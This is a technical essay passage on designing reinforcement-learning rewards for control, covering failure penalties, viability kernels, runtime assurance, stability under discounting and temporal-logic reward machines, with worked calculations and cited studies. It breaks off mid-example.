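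In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) cover reaching a goal region and staying there under random dynamics. Their method requires an existing fallback controller that provably does this, though perhaps slowly or wastefully. At each step, the wrapper applies either the learned policy's action or the fallback's, depending on the learned value estimate and a random draw. The authors prove that the combination still reaches the goal region and stays there, and they bound the probability that it settles later than a given time. In four simulated tasks, the wrapper achieved the highest goal-reaching rate the tests could show.

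The guarantee comes from the fallback controller, so it would hold whatever reward the learned policy was trained on. For the pendulum, the designer would need a swing-up controller that had been proven to work before training began, whereas De Lellis and colleagues' method requires only the bounds of the base reward and some policy whose return exceeds σ.

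## Setting the penalty for failure

Many requirements forbid an outcome rather than set a target. For example, a drone must not hit a wall, and a walking robot must not fall. Designers usually subtract a large penalty from the reward when the controller fails, and they mostly choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. If the penalty is too small, the optimal policy may fail, because the rewards it collects before failing outweigh the penalty.

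### States that are already lost

The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter. Suppose the pendulum now starts near the top and fails if it leans more than 90 degrees from upright. A rod at rest at 30 degrees has not failed, but the motor is too weak to hold it there, and the torque from gravity grows as the rod falls. Even with full opposing torque from the first step, the rod passes 90 degrees after 17 steps. An upright rod moving at 2 radians per second will also fail, because the motor can't stop it in time.

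The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. A safe controller has to keep the state inside the kernel, since failure is inevitable once the state leaves. The kernel depends on the plant and the failure set, not on the reward.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, for a deterministic plant, there is a finite number p\* such that with any penalty above p\*, every optimal policy is safe from every state in the kernel. They assume that from any state outside the kernel, the system fails within some fixed number of steps T_f, whatever the controller does.

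These policies are also the best safe policies under the original reward. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the penalty does not affect its return. Raising the penalty further therefore does not change which policies are optimal.

To find p\*, compare a step that leaves the kernel with one that stays inside. Four quantities describe the rewards:

- R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel.
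- R_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside.
- R_U is the highest reward for any action in a state outside the kernel, which the derivation takes to be at least 0.
- V_min is the value of the best safe policy from the worst starting state in the kernel.

If W is the highest value of any state outside the kernel, leaving earns at most R_out + γW, and staying earns at least R_in + γV_min. Leaving is never optimal if

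$$R_{out}+\gamma W<R_{in}+\gamma V_{min}$$

Outside the kernel, the controller can collect at most T_f + 1 rewards before the run ends. The penalty p arrives at most T_f steps later, so its weight is at least γ^(T_f):

$$W\le R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}-p\,\gamma^{T_f}$$

Putting this bound into the condition and solving for p gives

$$p^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{out}-R_{in}}{\gamma}-V_{min}\right]$$

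The bracketed term is an upper limit on what a controller could gain by leaving the kernel. The factor in front makes up for the discounting of the penalty between the exit and the failure.

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst safe value is 0. Then R_U and R_out are 1, and R_in and V_min are 0. With γ = 0.9 and five steps to failure, the bracket is 4.69 + 1.11 = 5.80, and dividing by 0.9⁵ = 0.590 gives 9.8. The same calculation for other cases gives:

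| γ | p\* for 5 steps to failure | p\* for 50 steps to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 68 |
| 0.999 | 7.0 | 53 |

A smaller penalty may be enough on a particular plant, because the formula combines the best rewards outside the kernel with the worst rewards inside it.

### Delay makes the penalty grow

With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps to failure, the bracket is only about 11, but the penalty has to be 194 times larger because an event 50 steps away has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.0052. A low discount factor gives distant failures little weight, and the penalty required grows exponentially with the time to failure.

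Without discounting, this growth disappears. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* includes a version of its task with γ = 1 and a time limit, in which a violation ends the run. If the reward for arriving is α, the penalty for a violation only has to exceed α, as long as the weight on running costs is small enough for a compliant run to end with a positive return. A violating run then has a negative return no matter how late the violation comes.

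Raising γ does not always lower the required penalty. Massiani and colleagues solve an example exactly in continuous time, where a reward t seconds away has weight e^(−t/τ) and a larger τ corresponds to a higher γ. A robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per second until it reaches the far end, which takes 5 seconds from the near edge. If it drives off the near edge, it receives +1 per second while it falls. For a fall of one second, the penalty has to exceed about 59 when τ = 0.2, 4.4 when τ = 1 and 5.4 when τ = 10. The required penalty rises again for large τ because the negative rewards from the safe drive count almost in full.

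The designer can also shorten the delay by penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. If a crash takes 50 steps but a sensor can detect within 5 that it is certain, the sufficient penalty at γ = 0.9 falls from 2,150 to 9.8. For the pendulum, the designer could end the run as soon as the rod leans more than 30 degrees and is not swinging back. Penalising every angle above 30 degrees would be stricter than the requirement, because a rod swinging back towards upright may still be recoverable.

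### How the other rewards change the penalty

Massiani and colleagues computed the required penalties for a simple satellite. Its state is its distance from the planet and its radial speed, and a thruster pushes it in or out. It fails if the distance drops to 1 or reaches 15, and its task is to settle at a distance of 10. They divided the states into a 401 × 301 grid and solved for the optimal values directly, using a discount factor of γ = 0.6, so a penalty for failing ten steps later is multiplied by only 0.006.

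If the reward is 1 for resting exactly at the equilibrium and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty is enough. The satellite can reach the equilibrium from every state in the kernel and from no state outside it, so only safe policies receive any reward.

This reward is sparse, so a designer might instead give a reward of 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11. The required penalty is then 111. A satellite that crosses this band too fast to stop still receives the reward before it crashes.

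In the other example, the reward decreases with control effort and drops by 1 whenever the radial speed is at least 2. This raises the required penalty to 136. From some states in the kernel, the satellite has to move fast for a while to avoid crashing, so the safe manoeuvre incurs deductions that an early crash would cut short.

Massiani and colleagues draw design rules from these cases. Rewards that are positive inside the kernel and negative outside it never raise the required penalty and may lower it, while rewards with the opposite signs can raise it. A designer rarely knows the kernel exactly, but can often apply the rules anyway. For the satellite, for example, a bonus given only at the right distance and a low speed would exclude most of the crossings that end in a crash.

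Negative running rewards are a particular problem when failure ends the run, because failing also stops the negative rewards. In the example with rewards between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers V_min to −10 at γ = 0.9 and raises the penalty for five steps to failure from 9.8 to 18.8. In general, adding a constant c to every reward lowers p\* by cγ/(1 − γ), because the constant is added forever in a safe run but only until failure in a failed one. The ranking among safe runs stays the same because they never end.

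*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related fault in a method that ends runs with some probability when the robot breaks a limit. A higher chance of termination shrinks the penalties for power use and jerky motion along with the task reward, so the robot can reduce those penalties by breaking a limit. The remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use.

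A reward for staying alive can discourage movement. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found that a simulated one-legged hopper learned to stand still in some training settings, which is safe and earns the survival reward without hopping.

### Switching between a trusted and an untrusted controller

An engineer may want to try out a new, untrusted controller on an aircraft while keeping an old one as a safety backup. At each step, the learned policy then chooses only which of the two controllers to use. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) derives a penalty for this problem, where the policy receives a reward for every step on which it uses the untrusted controller.

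A common switching rule looks ahead and allows the untrusted controller as long as it does not lead to an unsafe state. Miller and colleagues use a three-state plant to show how this rule fails. In the first state, the safety controller keeps the system where it is, and the untrusted controller moves it to the second state. From there, both controllers lead to a crash. A one-step lookahead allows the move to the second state, even though that state is outside the viability kernel. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the path from the first move to the crash can be longer than any fixed lookahead.

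A stricter rule keeps the system in states from which the safety controller alone can avoid failure. This is safe but can give up reward unnecessarily. Suppose that in the second state the untrusted controller would return the system to the first, while the safety controller would crash. Using the untrusted controller at every step is then safe and earns 1/(1 − γ), but under the stricter rule the system never uses it and earns 0. The kernel contains both states because, from each, some sequence of the two controllers avoids failure.

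Miller and colleagues assume a deterministic plant with n states and rewards between 0 and r_max. They replace the reward in every unsafe state with

$$-\frac{r_{max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)}$$

An unsafe policy that always takes the same action in the same state must enter an unsafe state within its first n states, because otherwise it would repeat a state and cycle safely forever. The penalty therefore has a weight greater than γⁿ and lowers the return by more than r_max/(1 − γ), the most that all the other rewards can add up to. Every unsafe policy of this kind thus has a negative return, while every safe policy has a return of at least 0. So a safe policy exists if and only if the optimal return from the start state is at least 0, and in that case the optimal policy is safe.

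Zero has the same role here as σ in De Lellis and colleagues' method, and the designer can compute the penalty without knowing the kernel or the time to failure. But n is usually far larger than T_f. For a pendulum table with 10,000 states, γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, this formula gives about 4 × 10⁴⁵, which is too large for a single-precision number. Massiani and colleagues' formula gives 68 with 50 steps to failure.

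In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of an episode, which was 150 steps for the car-following task and 400 for the others. With γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 420 times the largest reward in the car-following task and 1,490 times in the others. The change is sensible for failures within an episode, but a policy that enters a lost state just before the time limit receives no penalty.

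Miller and colleagues tested the learned switching policies in 100 randomised scenarios for each of five tasks and saw no failures. The policies used the untrusted controller 65% of the time for the car and 89% for the aircraft, compared with 20% and 48% for a method that computes reachable states. In two tasks with obstacles, the reachability method used the untrusted controller more than the learned policies did. They evaluated the policy after each of 20 rounds of training and chose among the safe ones, so the penalty alone does not explain the absence of failures.

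### When the time to failure has no limit

The assumption that failure comes within T_f steps always holds for a deterministic plant with finitely many states. If the system could run for more steps than there are lost states without failing, it would revisit one of them and could then repeat the same loop forever without failing.

The assumption can fail when the state is continuous. With full torque, the pendulum can balance at about 23.6 degrees. A rod at rest slightly beyond that angle cannot be recovered, but it falls very slowly at first. Starting ten times closer to that angle makes the fall take about 12 steps longer. No T_f therefore covers every case, and the theorem gives no finite penalty.

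Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this conflict with the smooth models that control engineers normally use, but consider those models unrealistic at the edge of the kernel. For example, a standard model of walking has states from which a fall is certain but takes infinitely many steps. They argue that in practice, a walker that can avoid falling can stop within two steps.

For smooth dynamics in continuous time, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, use a penalty that grows with the distance outside the permitted region. As the penalty's weight increases, the optimal values approach those of the constrained problem. At any finite weight, however, the optimal path may leave the region, because a brief, shallow excursion incurs only a small penalty. *Safe Value Functions* avoids this problem by applying the full penalty to any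 entry into the failure set.

### Random disturbances

If gusts can push a drone into a wall from any position, no state is perfectly safe, so the viability kernel is empty. A designer could instead use a weaker definition of viability. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. But a penalty does not reliably enforce a requirement that allows a small risk of failure, so such requirements need other methods.

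When failure can be avoided with certainty despite the randomness, Miller and colleagues divide their penalty by the probability of the least likely n-step path. If the rarest transition has probability 0.1, a path of 50 such transitions has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so the penalty becomes 10⁵⁰ times larger.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask for the lowest achievable probability of failure instead of zero. They consider undiscounted tasks that end in either a goal or a failure, and give a sufficient penalty of

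$$(R_{max}-R_{min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or −R_min if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. D is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that is sure to finish, and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. If rewards span a range of 1, runs last up to 50 steps on average and C is 0.05, the penalty is 1,000. The less influence the controller has over the outcome, the larger the penalty must be to make that influence worth using.

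They also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. That can't be true in general, because the task reward may already favour the safe route, as the satellite's sparse reward does.

D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm instead uses the gap between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far. In a simulated navigation task, this led to far fewer collisions than three standard methods did, though the controller earned less reward for progress towards the goal.

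### Policies that stay random

Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, adds a bonus for randomness to the return. A setting called the temperature controls the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action some probability, including those that lead to failure, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe.

If a state has one safe and one unsafe action, and the safe action's value is 10 higher, the optimal policy picks the unsafe one with probability 0.00005 at a temperature of 1 and 0.12 at a temperature of 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. Massiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that a large enough finite penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. Engineers often deploy the version of the policy that always takes the most probable action, and this version is completely safe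 above some finite penalty.

The randomness can even improve safety. In one experiment, the pendulum started upright, and the controller received a penalty of 90 for letting the rod pass 90 degrees and a reward for leaning it towards 40 degrees, where the motor cannot hold it. At higher temperatures, the learned controller kept the rod closer to upright, because states near the edge of the kernel leave fewer safe actions to choose from. It also withstood stronger random disturbances to its torque than those in training.

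### Learning with a large penalty

The formula for p\* requires information that designers often don't have, including the edge of the kernel and the worst safe value. They can learn the kernel by setting all rewards to 0 and penalizing failure by any positive amount. Every state in the kernel then has an optimal value of 0, and every lost state has a negative one. But the learner has to fail often enough to estimate the negative values, which may be very close to 0 if discounting is heavy.

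The theorem sets no upper limit on the penalty, but it applies to exact optimal values. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network estimates those values. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradient estimates noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious.

*Trajectory First* (2025) shows this caution in a robot that has to press a button. With greatly increased collision penalties, one learning method produced policies that never touched the button. A method that first searched for good trajectories, then started training from them, still solved the task.

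Even a small penalty can stop exploration. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must find a hidden path and is penalized 1/128 for each step off it. The agent can avoid every such step, so the penalty does not change the optimal policy. But in training, the success rate fell to zero for every network design, because the agents learned to stay on squares already found to be safe until time ran out. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states raised the success rates of two designs to 55–60%.

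Ending the run on failure can also go wrong. In early trials for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), training runs ended on collision, and the reward had no term for keeping clear of obstacles. The robot arm came to collide in every run, possibly because a collision ended the constant penalty it received at each step. The final design lets the simulated arm pass through obstacles and applies a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside one. This allows learning to continue after a mistake, but the optimal policy may now include a short collision if it avoids a long detour.

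## Rewards for stability and small steady-state error

A controller can avoid every failure and still not do its job. A drone that should hover at a point may circle it forever without hitting anything. A controller makes a target *stable* if the state stays near the target whenever it starts near it, and converges to it over time. *Reward system design for incorporating control performance* (Nagaki, 2015) lists four classical measures of a controller's response, including the *steady-state error*, the deviation from the target that remains in the end. A stable target has no steady-state error, though engineers often accept a small one.

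### The quadratic cost

The classical reward for stability penalizes squared error and squared effort. For a plant with one state x and one input u, the cost per step is qx² + u², and the reward is the negative of the cost. The standard pendulum reward has the same form. If the plant is linear, the optimal action is the state times a constant that the designer can calculate.

Without discounting, the optimal controller stabilises a linear plant if some controller can stabilise it and every motion of the plant affects the cost. With q = 0, for example, the second condition fails, and the optimal policy is to do nothing even if the state grows without limit. *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) cites Kalman's 1960 complaint that engineers "tacitly and incorrectly" took optimal systems to be stable.

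Discounting adds another way to lose stability. Take the plant x′ = 1.1x + u, whose state grows by 10% per step if left alone, and the cost 0.001x² + u². Suppose the lowest total cost from x is px² for some number p. The Bellman equation, with a minimum because these are costs, is then

$$p\,x^2=\min_u\big[0.001x^2+u^2+\gamma p\,(1.1x+u)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

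$$u=-\frac{1.1\,\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}\,x,\qquad x'=\frac{1.1}{1+\gamma p}\,x$$

Putting this action back into the first equation gives the *Riccati equation* for p:

$$p=0.001+\frac{1.21\,\gamma p}{1+\gamma p}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma p^2+(1-1.211\gamma)\,p-0.001=0$$

For γ = 0.8 this is 0.8p² + 0.0312p − 0.001 = 0, and the positive solution is p = 0.0209. The optimal controller therefore multiplies the state by 1.1/1.0167 = 1.082 at every step, and the state diverges. Other discount factors give:

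| γ | p | Optimal action | Factor per step | State after 100 steps, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0209 | −0.018x | 1.082 | 2,600 |
| 0.91 | 0.1212 | −0.109x | 0.991 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.2058 | −0.186x | 0.914 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.2156 | −0.195x | 0.905 | 0.00005 |

The factor falls below 1 once γ exceeds 0.1/0.111 ≈ 0.901.

At γ = 0.8, letting the state grow has a lower total cost than holding it constant. With no control, the cost grows by a factor of 1.21 per step, but discounting multiplies it by 0.8, so each step's discounted cost is 0.968 times the previous one and the total is 0.031x². Merely holding the state constant requires u = −0.1x at every step, for a total cost of 0.055x².

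A discounted quadratic cost can stay finite while the state grows, as long as the growth factor per step is below 1/√γ. That limit is 1.118 for γ = 0.8 and 1.005 for γ = 0.99. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that the cost is finite exactly when growth is below this limit, provided that the plant's motions affect the cost. A designer who has to keep γ = 0.8 can still get a stable controller in this example by raising the weight on x² from 0.001 to more than 0.015.

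### How close to 1 the discount factor must be

Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017) studied this question for general nonlinear plants in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. They assume that the plant is controllable in a suitable sense and that the cost reflects the state's distance from the target. Under these assumptions, they show "semiglobal practical" stability, which means that for any bounded region of starting states and any tolerance around the target, the optimal controller brings the state from that region to within the tolerance if γ is close enough to 1. Stronger assumptions give stronger forms of stability. For linear plants with quadratic costs, a γ close enough to 1 gives full stability.

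A short calculation shows where such conditions come from. Let V(x) be the lowest total cost from x, and g the cost of the current step under the optimal policy. Since V(x) = g + γV(x′),

$$V(x')=\frac{V(x)-g}{\gamma}$$

So V falls from one step to the next exactly when g > (1 − γ)V(x), that is, when the current step accounts for more than a fraction 1 − γ of the total cost. In the example with γ = 0.99, the current step's cost is 0.0357x², or 17% of the total, so V falls because the threshold is 1%. With γ = 0.8, the current step accounts for 6% of the total, which is below the 20% threshold, and V rises.

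A *Lyapunov function* is zero at the target, is positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. Under mild conditions on its shape, finding one proves stability without computing the trajectories. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016) show in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* that V is a Lyapunov function if it is at most C times the lowest possible cost of the current step, for some C below 1/(1 − γ).

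This test needs only an upper bound on V, so a designer can apply it without knowing the optimal policy. But it can be far too strict because it ignores the cost of the control action. In the example, it requires γ above about 0.995, although 0.901 is enough. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) gives an explicit bound for nonlinear plants, which is also about 0.995 for this plant.

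Raising γ can at first cause instability. In *Discounted LQR*, de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) give a linear plant with two state variables whose optimal controller is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above that. The plant comes to rest without control. With γ near 0 the controller does almost nothing, so the plant stays stable, but with γ = 0.05 the optimal controller destabilises it.

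An older test based on V certifies stability for this plant only when γ ≥ 0.97, while a new one by de Brusse and colleagues certifies it when γ ≥ 0.30. An engineer with a linear model doesn't need either test, since the eigenvalues of the controlled plant show whether it is stable. The tests are meant for learners that estimate V without a model.

Learned policies are not exactly optimal. If the chosen action is worse than the best one by ε, V falls only when g > (1 − γ)V(x) + ε. Close to the target, g and V are both small, so even a small constant ε can stop the state from getting closer. de Priester and Sanfelice (2026), in *Intrinsic Closed-Loop Practical Asymptotic Stability in Discrete-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove that near-optimal policies for deterministic plants bring the state into a neighbourhood of the target. This neighbourhood shrinks to the target as the approximation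 error goes to zero and then γ goes to 1. They conclude that the discounted objective often doesn't need to be changed for the deployed policy to be stable.

The size of the neighbourhood can depend heavily on γ. Suppose the learned controller for x′ = 1.1x + u has a constant error of 0.01 in u. With γ = 0.99, the closed loop is x′ = 0.914x + 0.01, so the state settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.12. With γ = 0.91, the closed loop is still stable, but the state settles at about 1.1.

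### A Lyapunov function as a potential

It is tempting to reward a controller for reducing a Lyapunov function L. If the designer does this with the potential Φ = −L, the added reward is

$$F=L(x)-\gamma L(x')$$

As with any potential, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If that policy diverges, it still diverges after the designer adds F.

In the example with γ = 0.8 and L = x², the optimal controller moves the state from 1 to 1.082, so L rises from 1 to 1.17. F is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.17 = 0.06, which rewards the controller for moving away from the target. F is positive whenever L grows by a factor of less than 1/γ. Over an infinite run, the discounted total of F is 1 both for this controller and for one that brings the state to zero.

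A Lyapunov potential can help a learner find a stabilising policy if that policy is already optimal, but a learner that improves with this potential may be approaching an optimal policy that is unstable.

Leaving out the discount factor does change the optimum, which is usually a fault but helps here. The plain decrease in L can be split into two parts:

$$x^2-x'^2=(x^2-\gamma x'^2)-(1-\gamma)\,x'^2$$

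The first part is the potential term, and the second is an extra penalty on the state. With γ = 0.8, the extra penalty is 0.2x′², which has the same effect as raising the weight on x² from 0.001 to 0.251. The optimal controller then multiplies the state by 0.71 per step. The plain difference therefore stabilises this plant only because it contains the extra penalty, which the designer could have added directly.

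### Squared or absolute errors

A stable controller can still settle away from its target if staying there takes effort. Suppose a heater should keep a room 10 degrees warmer than outside, and the room loses 10% of the temperature difference x per step, so x′ = 0.9x + u, where u is the heating. Staying at 10 takes u = 1. With the cost (x − 10)² + u², the optimal controller settles at 9.90 degrees without discounting, at 9.79 with γ = 0.9 and at 9.01 with γ = 0.5. The penalty for heating comes before the benefit, so heavier discounting makes the room colder. Replacing u² with (u − 1)² removes the error, but the designer has to know that u = 1 holds the target.

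In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control* (2014), Engel and Babuška found a steady-state error even with no penalty on control effort. Their simulated robot arm had to lift an unknown payload from the hanging position to horizontal and hold it there. They compared a quadratic reward, −(5e² + 0.1ω²), with one based on absolute values, −(5|e| + 0.1|ω|), and one based on square roots, where e is the error in the angle and ω is the angular velocity. They ran 50 experiments for each reward, with 200 two-second trials per experiment.

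| Reward | Mean steady-state error (radians) | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.1416 | Fastest early improvement |
| Absolute value | 0.0452 | Slower at first, settled about as soon |
| Square root | 0.2492 | Unstable |

Squaring makes the penalty for small errors very small. A lasting error of 0.1 radians adds a penalty of 0.05 per step, or 5 in total if γ = 0.99, while a single step at 10 radians per second adds 10. A policy that stops short of the target can therefore have a higher return than one that reaches it, if stopping short avoids one such step. With absolute values, the lasting error adds 50 in total and the fast step adds 1. In one typical response, roughly the first ten steps made up more than 90% of the total quadratic penalty but only about 60% of the absolute one.

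Engel and Babuška blame the reward and its discounting. I think imperfect learning is at least part of the cause, because the optimal policy for the quadratic reward would not stop short. From rest at an error of 0.1, the arm could reach the target in ten steps at 0.5 radians per second. The speed penalty would be only 0.25, compared with 5 for staying put. The quadratic reward penalizes stopping short only lightly, but still enough to make it suboptimal, so better training might also have reduced the error.

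The absolute value also makes stability easier to guarantee. Suppose some controller can keep the distance from the target after k steps below Lω^k times its starting value, where L and ω are now constants, and the cost is the distance to the power κ. The condition of Gaitsgory and colleagues then holds for

$$\gamma>\frac{L^{\kappa}-1}{L^{\kappa}-\omega^{\kappa}}$$

With L = 2 and ω = 0.9, γ has to exceed 0.940 for squared distance and 0.909 for plain distance.

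### Whether the reward needs velocity terms

Engel and Babuška kept the velocity term because learning slowed when its weight was very low. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, from September 2026, tests whether such terms are needed. It trained controllers with PPO on seven simulated tasks, using five random seeds per setting. The reward was a position term minus β times the squared speed, with β varied from 0 upwards.

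A test run counted as a success only if the system was close to the target and slow at the same time. For the two-link pendulums, for example, both links had to be within 0.15 radians of upright and slower than 0.5 radians per second. The study also measured the longest time the system stayed in this condition without interruption. With β = 0, success rates ranged from 87% for a robot arm to 100% for three of the pendulum tasks, so the controllers learned to brake without any reward for being slow.

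A position reward can favor braking even though, at a given position and speed, the immediate reward is the same for every action. Braking keeps the system near the target over the following steps, and the value function includes the higher rewards earned there.

At the largest β tested, the robot arm's average stay fell from 14.9 seconds to 1.5 and a humanoid's from 6.7 to 0.09, while two of the pendulum tasks had no successes. Rare fast movements produced huge penalties, which made the values hard to learn. Capping the squared speed at 4 largely prevented this. In one run with β = 1, a two-link pendulum stayed upright for 0.02 seconds without the cap and 5.7 seconds with it.

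The controller still has to observe velocity. When the study removed velocity from the observations but kept the same position reward, the average stays changed as follows:

| Task | Stay with velocity observed (s) | Stay without (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-link pendulum driven at the first joint | 7.00 | 0.0002 |
| Pole on a cart | 7.81 | 0.63 |
| Two-link pendulum on a cart | 8.88 | 0.017 |
| Quadcopter | 10.09 | 0 |
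| Robot arm | 14.86 | 11.54 |
| Humanoid | 6.74 | 5.28 |

A force that depends only on position acts like a spring, and a mass on a frictionless spring oscillates for ever. The study proves more generally that if the plant has no damping of its own, no smooth policy that uses only the current position can stabilise it. The two-link pendulum on a cart still met the success condition at some point in 99.5% of runs but could not stay there. The arm and the humanoid did better because the arm's joint motors and the humanoid's ground contacts supply damping.

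The finding about rewards has an exception. The robot arm has seven joints, so it can hold its hand still while its elbow drifts. When the reward covered only the hand's position and orientation, the arm met the speed limit 9% of the time, compared with 76% when the reward covered the position of every joint. Adding a velocity term with a weight of 0.001 fixed the problem. A designer can therefore leave out velocity terms if the position terms cover everything that should come to rest, and otherwise should include a small velocity term.

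A difference in the amount of training data may explain the disagreement with Engel and Babuška. Their learner had 20,000 time steps per experiment, while most of the PPO controllers trained on about 5.7 billion. The 2026 study covers only simulated tasks and one learning algorithm, so a small velocity term may still be worthwhile for a learner on a real machine with little data.

### Which controllers a quadratic cost can produce

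In 1964 Kalman asked the reverse question of which stabilising linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost. For continuous-time plants with one input and no discounting, he found that these are roughly the controllers whose feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Many stabilising controllers fail this condition.

For x′ = 1.1x + u, the Riccati equation gives the answer directly. Without discounting, solving it for the state weight q gives

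$$q=\frac{p\,(p-0.21)}{1+p}$$

A positive q requires p > 0.21, so the factor 1.1/(1 + p) must lie between 0 and 0.909. But any factor between −1 and 1 stabilises the plant, so more than half of the stabilising range is never optimal, whatever the weights.

Negative factors waste effort because they overshoot. A factor of −0.5 leaves an error of the same size as a factor of 0.5, but it requires an action of size 1.6|x| instead of 0.6|x|. Factors between 0.909 and 1 reduce the error too slowly. A factor of 0.95 takes a total squared effort of 0.231x², compared with 0.210x² for 0.909, and leaves larger errors along the way.

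Discounting makes some of the slow controllers optimal because it gives later effort less weight. With γ = 0.9, every factor between 0 and 1 is optimal for some q. No value of γ makes a negative factor optimal.

These limits matter only if the requirement specifies more than stability, for example that a lift must approach its floor slowly for the passengers' comfort, because plenty of stabilising controllers are still available. Without discounting, no choice of weights on x² and u² gives a factor of 0.95. The cost (u + 0.15x)² does, since it is zero only when u = −0.15x, but the designer must already know the controller to write it.

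## Turning temporal-logic requirements into rewards

Some requirements specify conditions that must be met in order. Suppose a delivery robot has to visit a storeroom A, then a workbench B, and never touch a wet patch of floor C. In the corridor between A and B, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already visited A, so a reward based only on its position is not enough. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements, and a designer can translate its formulas into rewards mechanically.

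*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) starts from simple statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at A", and joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It adds four operators about time. F φ means that φ holds now or at some later step, and G φ that φ holds now and at every later step. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, and φ U ψ that φ keeps holding until ψ does, which must happen eventually. The robot's requirement is

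$$F(A\wedge F B)\;\wedge\;G\,\neg C$$

Every infinite run either satisfies the formula or violates it. When the plant is random, the usual aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) write pole balancing as G up ("always up") and pendulum swing-up as F G up ("eventually always up").

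### From a formula to a reward machine

An *automaton* keeps track of how far a run has got with the formula. It has a few states of its own and changes state according to which statements are true at each step. The robot's requirement needs four:

| Automaton state | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: A not yet visited | Go to 1 | Stay | Go to "failed" |
| 1: A visited | Stay | Go to 2 | Go to "failed" |
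| 2: A, then B visited | Stay | Stay | Go to "failed" |
| Failed | Stay | Stay | Stay |

Passing B before A changes nothing, because the robot still has to return to B after A. A run satisfies the formula if it reaches state 2 and stays there forever.

The designer then adds the automaton's state to the plant's state. On a 10 × 10 grid, this *product* has 400 states, each a position paired with an automaton state. The robot moves according to the plant's transition probabilities, and its position determines how the automaton's state changes. A policy on the product can send the robot to A when the automaton is in state 0 and to B when it is in state 1.

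If the job ends at B, the robot only has to avoid C until then. This makes the requirement *co-safe*, which means that a finite stretch of a run is enough to prove that the run satisfies it. For co-safe formulas, *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) gives a reward of 1 for the move that completes the formula and 0 for every other move, and then ends the run. Without discounting, a run's return is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the expected return equals the probability of success.

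A *reward machine* is an automaton with rewards attached to its transitions. It has a set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state and a rule for the reward. Both rules use the current machine state and the plant's latest transition. The robot's reward machine is the table above with a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2.

This construction needs a finite number of plant states. For continuous plants, Lavaei and colleagues divide the state space into cells and bound the resulting error in the success probability by the product of the number of steps, the cell size and two constants of the problem. The bound can be very loose. In a task of keeping a room between 19 and 21 degrees, Q-learning with a cell size of 0.01 gave a success probability of 0.970, compared with an optimum of 0.975, but the error bound was 0.247. With a cell size of 0.05, the learned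 success probability was still 0.954, but the bound was 1.23, which is uninformative because an error in a probability can't exceed 1.

### How discounting can favour the wrong route

Most learning algorithms discount future rewards, so the return no longer equals the probability of success. Suppose the requirement is the simplest one, F goal (eventually reach the goal), and the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival. One route always reaches the goal but takes 100 steps. Another reaches it in one step with probability one half and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever.

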